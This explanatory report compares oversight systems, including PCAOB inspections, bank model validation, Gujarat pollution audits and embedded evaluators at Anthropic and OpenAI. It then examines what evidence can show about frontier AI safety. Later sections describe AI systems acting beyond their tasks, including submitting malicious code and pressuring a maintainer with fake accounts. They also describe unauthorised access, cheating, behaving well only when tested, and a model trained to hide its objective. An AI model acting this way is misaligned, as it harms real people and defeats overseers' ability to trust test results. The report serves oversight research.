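The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Part I.A of its inspection reports lists the audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. A finding there means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the accounts were right, not that they were wrong. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a finding, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho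 and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market by value. Inspection results outside the Big Four are worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that the PCAOB found problems in 39 percent of audits in 2024 and nearly half in 2023 across all the firms it inspected. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports problems in 66 percent of brokerage audits in 2025, down from more than 75 percent.

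Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates probably overstate how common poor audits are. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, adds that inspection reports are not meant to assess a firm comprehensively.

#### Whether the improvement is real

EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical, estimating that the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent in 2025, not 8, if earlier trends had continued. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000, but that figure can't show whether the cause was better audits, gentler inspectors or an easier selection of audits.

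The article also cites the dates on the reports as evidence. The 2024 inspection reports on the Big Four all had the same date, while the 2025 reports were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. A firm has 30 days to object to a draft of its report, and the board can then remove findings. In July 2026, the law firm King & Spalding advised auditors that there had never been a better time to challenge findings. The article calls it plausible that the board or the SEC removed some, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

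BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, so favours for the four largest firms can't be the whole explanation, though a more lenient regulator would improve every firm's results. Outsiders can't settle the question because Sarbanes-Oxley keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. A company's audit committee can ask its auditor for them.

#### The board's legal position

The PCAOB was still operating in late 2026, but with less independence. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that this provision broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of such bills (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The trade publication Canadian Accountant reports cuts of nine percent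 to the board's budget and about five percent to its staff.

The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But in November 2026 it created five enforcement units, including one named "super intelligence", according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (2026).

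An anonymous accountant is arguing in court that the board's funding, appointments and disciplinary hearings are unconstitutional. The Justice Department has defended the board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). The constitutional questions remain open because an appeals court ruled in June 2026 only that the accountant could not stay anonymous, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

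For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would need protection for its budget and members as well as powers over auditors.

### The expectation gap

Even a good audit gives only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Many people expect more, and may take a passed audit to mean that nobody is stealing from the company or that it will still be in business in three years. But a manager could steal $50,000 from the bicycle wholesaler without making its accounts materially wrong, and a company with honest accounts can still go bankrupt. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of audits and what auditors deliver the "expectation gap".

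In 1993, the accounting scholar Brenda Porter identified three parts of the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver. Some expectations are unreasonable, such as a guarantee that there is no fraud. Others are reasonable, but the standards don't require auditors to meet them. The third part comes from auditors who fall short of existing standards. The profession can try to correct unreasonable expectations by explaining its work better, but closing the second part takes stricter standards, and closing the third takes better audits.

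Public misunderstanding of audits doesn't explain Wirecard, though audit firms have an obvious interest in blaming it. Investors who assumed that the auditor had asked the bank about €1 billion of cash were expecting basic work. Audits of AI developers could easily produce a wider gap between what auditors check and what the public thinks they check. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will state whether a developer substantially complied with its own framework, and many people will probably take a favorable statement to mean that the developer's AI is safe.

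### Checking the models that banks use

Banks use statistical models to predict which borrowers will default, estimate how much a portfolio might lose and flag payments that look like money laundering. A faulty model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main American bank supervisors, issued SR 11-7, guidance on this risk that became the standard reference.

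SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have them validated by people who had not built them. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. The validator first reviews the model's design. If the developers used only loans from years when house prices were rising, the estimate may be much too low for a recession. She then tests the model on loans the developers did not use to build it.

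Once the bank is using the model, the validator compares its predictions with what happened. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the total would usually be within about 30 of the predicted 200, so chance couldn't reasonably explain 320 defaults. But borrowers tend to default together when the economy weakens, so she has to work out whether the model was wrong or conditions changed. Either way, the bank may have to adjust the model or restrict its use.

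SR 11-7 called this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. They need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't stop the traders from using the model doesn't have enough influence.

Validation failed at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, when the bank's model reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio in London. The bank's own investigation later found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. This probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and made the portfolio look safer than it was. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades, though the error was not the main cause. An independent reviewer could have found the error by recalculating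 a few results by hand.

#### The 2026 revision

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge. The new guidance also rescinds other documents, including guidance on money-laundering models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

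The new guidance is less demanding. SR 11-7 applied to all banks, but its replacement is aimed mainly at those with more than $30 billion in assets, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validation if it takes precautions, such as limiting its use. The guidance also places more weight on how rigorous a review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This gives banks useful flexibility, though a reviewer who reports to the head of the team that built the model may find it hard to be rigorous.

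Banks now face very little consequence for ignoring the guidance. SR 11-7 was not law either, but examiners used it to judge banks. Under the new guidance, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, but until they can show one of these, a bank could skip validation without criticism.

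Model risk management has two advantages over most checks on frontier AI. Validators work inside the bank, where they can usually see the code, the data and the developers' own tests. Borrowers eventually repay or default, which shows whether a credit model's predictions were right. Both advantages are weaker when a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its code and data secret, though the guidance still expects the bank to understand the model's design and monitor its results.

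The 2026 guidance covers simpler kinds of AI but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. According to KPMG (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for public comment on them. Until the supervisors issue something more specific, a bank that replaces a conventional credit-scoring model with a large language model will have less guidance on how to check it.

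## What makes an auditor report bad news?

An auditor who depends on a client for future fees has a reason to soften the report. In finance, public inspections and bans on selling some other services to audit clients limit this conflict of interest, but the audited company still pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which someone other than the audited factory chose and paid the auditor. Under this arrangement, auditors made far fewer false reports, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

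### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. A factory that submitted no audit could have its water and electricity cut off.

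In practice, a factory could buy a good report. Taking and analysing the samples at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. Some auditors charged as little as 10,000 (then about $200). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

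Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to try a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They put 233 randomly chosen factories under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
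- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each factory has a one-in-five chance of a repeat measurement, an auditor who invents the readings at ten factories has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be rechecked.

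Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those factories, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, less common. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties for large breaches.

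Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the firms were more truthful about factories that had not hired them. The new system therefore did not work just by attracting more honest auditors.

#### What the experiment can't separate

Every factory in the treatment group got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the pay for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own in the second year.

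They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when somebody rechecks a few readings. If nobody rechecks, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. The higher fee alone would have given an auditor who had been inventing readings little reason to stop. It exceeded the average old price by about 21,000 rupees, but taking and analysing the samples added about 26,000 rupees to the auditor's costs.

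The new system did not reach factories that avoided audits. Roughly three in ten factories filed no report in either year, with no significant difference between the two groups. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries. A false reading of chimney gas is easy to prove because a second team can measure the gas again ten days later with the same equipment, but many claims about AI safety have no such measurement.

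### From factories to other auditors

Studies of credit-rating agencies, which Duflo and colleagues cite, also suggest that who pays for a rating affects it. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

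Higher pay may achieve little without checking. In Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Policymakers who want honest auditors can therefore change who selects them, who pays them and who rechecks their work. They can also change who may publish the results and who is liable for a bad audit, although the Gujarat experiment did not test either change. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as the factory, so a factory could not hide an honest report from the regulator. Auditors could already lose their certificates for false reports, but the threat was weak because hardly anyone checked the reports against actual pollution.

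### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

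A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the main terms. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with it as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

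Anthropic had more control over METR's earlier work. It could veto or redact any part of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic did neither, even though the review was critical.

Anthropic redacted much more of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table showing which important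 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Deeper access can therefore leave outsiders with less to check for themselves. METR had little to redact when it reviewed one company document, but after weeks inside the company it had learned much that a competitor would like to know. Readers of the November assessment have to rely more on METR's judgement, so it matters more who METR is and what it stands to lose.

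METR took no payment from Anthropic for that assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It accepted free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for AI use, and spent most of them on data analysis. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic therefore can't punish a critical report by cutting METR's fee, but it could withdraw the access that METR needs to do its work.

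#### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no for three reasons. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Gyges adds that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work.

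METR disclosed the social ties itself, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that they don't keep it silent. But outsiders can't tell whether a researcher softened a sentence or avoided a question because of a friendship. Staffing is easier to measure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the November assessment for eleven weeks, about half a year's work for one person. That is very little time to examine a frontier developer, though six people with continuing access could do more.

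Gyges is most convincing about auditors' authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR, and even the Illinois audit requirement will let a developer choose a different auditor.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot's access appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

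Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' written reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests and many past transcripts. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

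OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, even if it finds that one is deceiving its testers.

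Transluce can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like a company's audit committee, it can read what outsiders can't, and Transluce can take a dispute to it directly.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

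Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Requiring other evidence is reasonable, since financial auditors wouldn't rely on her word alone either. But if OpenAI declines to confirm her account and the records don't settle it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

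EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Outside researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has a role closer to consulting. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a larger conflict of interest than one that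 only hopes to be hired again.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay makes sense if a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but it is harder to justify for a finding about whether managers followed their own rules.

The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
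|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The factory | Random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | No fee for the November assessment; Anthropic gave free tokens | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who rechecks the work? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | No outside recheck announced | No outside recheck announced |
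| Who controls the report? | Auditor reports to factory and regulator | Auditor reports to factory and regulator | METR, with redactions in set categories | Transluce, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| What can a careless auditor lose? | Its certificate, in theory | Its certificate and some of its pay | Its reputation and future access | Its reputation and future access |

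METR and Transluce have done the most to change who pays auditors, but developers still choose them, and nobody has announced a plan to repeat a sample of their work. EconoTimes reported in October that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access.

These groups do report some bad news. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. But a company has good reason to welcome the discovery of a flaw it can repair, and much less reason to invite back an assessor who concludes that it should stop training its best model.

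### Proposals for better incentives

Brundage and colleagues propose institutions for frontier AI auditing that would change most of these incentives. Their accreditation programme would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so a group qualified to test for biological risks could not automatically audit a company's cybersecurity. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer, or from a developer to an auditor.

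Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of how good the audits are. These measures would provide some of the checks on auditors that the engineering colleges provided in Gujarat. A second team could repeat a safety test only if the developer had kept the exact version of the model and its settings, because a later version might behave differently.

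#### Taking payment and selection away from the developer

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. METR and Transluce already take no fee for their work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a nonprofit has to keep its donors interested, and they can also have ties to the industry.

A levy would be closer to the Gujarat system. Each developer would pay into a fund according to a formula, and an outside body would pay auditors from it. No developer could cut its payment because it disliked a report. Gujarat's fund came from money raised for a two-year study, so the experiment did not show how to finance such a system permanently.

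Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working at the study's factories in the first year, and they all measured the same pollutants. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified assessors, each with its own specialty. A random draw could easily send a group that studies models' inner workings to assess the risk of biological weapons. A more practical rule would let a public body choose from a list of suitable auditors, or at least require its approval before a developer dismisses one.

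#### Liability and safe harbours

Testing an AI system can involve trying to break its safeguards, which might violate the developer's terms of use or laws against hacking. An auditor who fears a lawsuit may avoid the tests most likely to find problems. A safe harbour, which is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, could reduce that fear.

Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith research and auditing if auditors follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", so that if an auditor certifies a test it never ran and the system later hurts someone, the victim can still seek compensation from the auditor. Legislators could therefore protect auditors who report honest findings without also protecting those who skip the tests.

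### Who would do the work, and who would profit

The shortage of qualified people affects all these proposals. Developers need the same specialists and can often pay them more. Long waiting periods would discourage some specialists from becoming auditors, while short ones would let auditors write reports about their next employer. Strict accreditation could also favour large consultancies over small research groups that know more about the models. Anthropic is already working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks.

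Audits can also be expensive for small developers. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20 percent. Current laws largely avoid this problem by applying their heaviest duties only to large companies. But a company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is, so an exemption could leave a risky model without an audit. A levy based on revenue could pay for audits of small developers as well.

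Some supporters of auditing would also profit from it. Brundage and colleagues' paper recommends that governments require audits of frontier AI when they buy it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells assurance for AI systems, and the requirement would bring such firms customers. Other co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. This conflict of interest is a reason not to let prospective auditors write the accreditation rules alone, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong, and few other people know the work as well.

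An impressive-looking audit could also give the public false reassurance. METR tried to prevent this in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, by denying that it had claimed to audit anything or to provide "meaningful oversight". OpenAI now presents its pilot, according to Mowshowitz, as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, although one of the pilot's assessments lasts only six weeks. Transluce itself warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight.

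Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees value in independent auditors but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and, as Khan also found, researchers have no settled way to measure loss of control. In Gujarat, the auditors knew the legal limit for each pollutant and could measure pollution reliably, so with better incentives they reported what they measured. Even an honest AI auditor may have no set limit to check against and no reliable way to measure the risk.

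## What can evidence about a frontier model establish?

Evidence about an AI model supports some claims much better than others, however honest the auditor. Testers can show that a model is able to write a working cyberattack by getting it to write one. Showing that a model has no tendency to deceive its developers is much harder, because a model that hides the tendency during tests gives the same answers as one that never had it. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage.

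### Five kinds of safety claim

"This model is safe" combines several claims, as "these accounts are fair" does in finance. The table sorts these claims by the evidence that could support them.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that could support it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | The model can break into a poorly protected web server | One genuine success | The model found the answer online |
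| An error rate is below a limit | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies give a wrong drug dose | A large random sample of realistic questions | Real users ask different questions |
| A safeguard withstands a stated effort | Ten experts can't extract weapon instructions in 100 hours each | Ten experts who try and fail | Somebody invents a better attack next month |
| The developer followed a process | Biologists tested every model before release | Dated test records, compared with release dates | Staff wrote the records afterwards |
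| A harmful tendency is absent | The model never works against its developer | No single test | The model behaves well only when tested |

One success can establish that a model has a capability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to find the limit.

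METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Anthropic also supplied a little evidence for this judgment. METR had found an earlier version, Mythos Preview, nearly as hard to measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

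A claim that a model can't do something may therefore need support from other kinds of evidence. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that this was unlikely, and the same search found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

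How far an auditor can rely on a model's reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it is doing. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists several lapses that the company disclosed, including exposing models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure. An auditor therefore has to check the developer's account of how it trained the model before relying on the model's reasoning.

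A claim that a safeguard resists attack means little unless it states how much effort testers spent trying to break it. No test can show that nobody can break a filter, but a developer could report that ten experts each spent 100 hours trying and failed, and a second team could repeat that test. The result doesn't cover an attacker with more time or a new technique, so the developer would need to repeat the test as attackers improve.

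### Why a harmful tendency is hard to rule out

Testers can sometimes easily show that a harmful tendency exists. In a July 2026 hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it.

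Nine runs are enough to show that the tendency exists under those conditions, but not to measure its rate precisely. If the runs were independent, a true rate from about 11 to 35 percent would fit the result. AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall, so a belief that everything was simulated is unlikely to explain the behaviour.

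Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so either could explain the lower attack rate.

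A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an auditor thinks, before any tests, that there is a 5 percent chance that a model tends to sabotage safety research. If a model with that tendency would reveal it in 1 percent of tests, it would get through 300 tests undetected with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A model without the tendency always passes. After 300 clean tests, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the model has the tendency at

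(0.05 × 0.049) / (0.05 × 0.049 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.0026,

or about a quarter of 1 percent. But a model that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them also passes with certainty. The 0.049 becomes 1, and the answer is 5 percent again, exactly where the auditor started. If she thinks a model with the tendency is equally likely to be of either type, 300 clean tests bring the chance down to 2.7 percent, and no number of further tests can bring it below about 2.6 percent. The 3/n rule from software testing has the same limitation.

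This reasoning is central to Seth and Sankarapu's case against relying on behavioural tests for such claims. It is strongest for a model that hides perfectly, but real models make mistakes. Testers can also make tests look more like ordinary work, or search the records of ordinary work. Both help, but a search can establish that something never happened only if the records are complete and the search is good enough to find it.

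In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access to real systems after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

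The wider search is much better evidence than the first, and finding the four known cases again was a useful test of the method, but four cases are very few. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known cases may also be easier to spot than any still undiscovered.

### Access levels and the audit gap

What an evaluator can establish also depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see. Seth and Sankarapu use a scale with five levels of access:

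- Behavioural (black-box) access covers only the model's inputs and outputs.
- With outside-the-box access, the checker can read documents about the model, such as descriptions of its training and the results of internal tests.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer.
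- State-embedded access, the highest level, is the kind a government could have from inside a developer.

The scale measures the size of their "audit gap". A is the level that a claim presupposes, and V is the level that independent evaluators routinely get. An outsider can check the claim if V is at least as high as A. Otherwise, the gap runs from V to A.

California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model escapes human oversight while staff use it inside the company. Suppose the developer tells the state that it has assessed this risk and found it negligible. To check the claim properly, an evaluator would need to examine the model's internal workings, which requires at least grey-box access. Evaluators usually get only behavioural access, so they lack both the documents and the access to internals that they would need.

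Seth and Sankarapu's definition of A is less clear than this. Formally, A is the access assumed by the evidence that a law accepts. Their table codes SB 53 as needing behavioural and outside-the-box access, because it accepts summaries and documents. But they place it at grey-box or above in their diagram, which reflects the access that the claim needs. The diagram's version is more useful, since under the formal definition a legislature could shrink the gap by accepting weaker evidence.

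They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim. Suppose the Californian developer ran 2,000 tests and the model never tried to evade monitoring. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, because the model is available only inside the company. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could also produce the same results. Giving an evaluator access to the model would solve only the first problem. A fragile claim may still be true, but people tend to treat it as better supported than it is.

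Documents and model internals provide evidence about different things, so the five levels don't really form a ranking. An evaluator with the weights can study what a model computes but may not know which tests the developer skipped. Evaluators also get mixtures of the levels. For its June test of Mythos 5, METR could query the model but received little information from Anthropic, while for its October review it read only a long internal report.

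Broader access seems to help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. In a later progress report, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access had let it put limits on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But even with access, the evidence can still be hard to interpret. After weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn, METR found that much of what it had seen had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain.

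### What inspectors can find inside a model

Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so an inspector who can examine those computations might tell the models apart. This is the main reason to hope that interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, can support claims that behavioural tests can't.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes the best-known trial, a game that researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of pleasing the automated graders that score answers during training, even where users would dislike the result. They trained it on documents about 52 invented grader biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when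 asked.

Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out the objective. The fourth team failed to do so when it could only send the model questions and read the replies.

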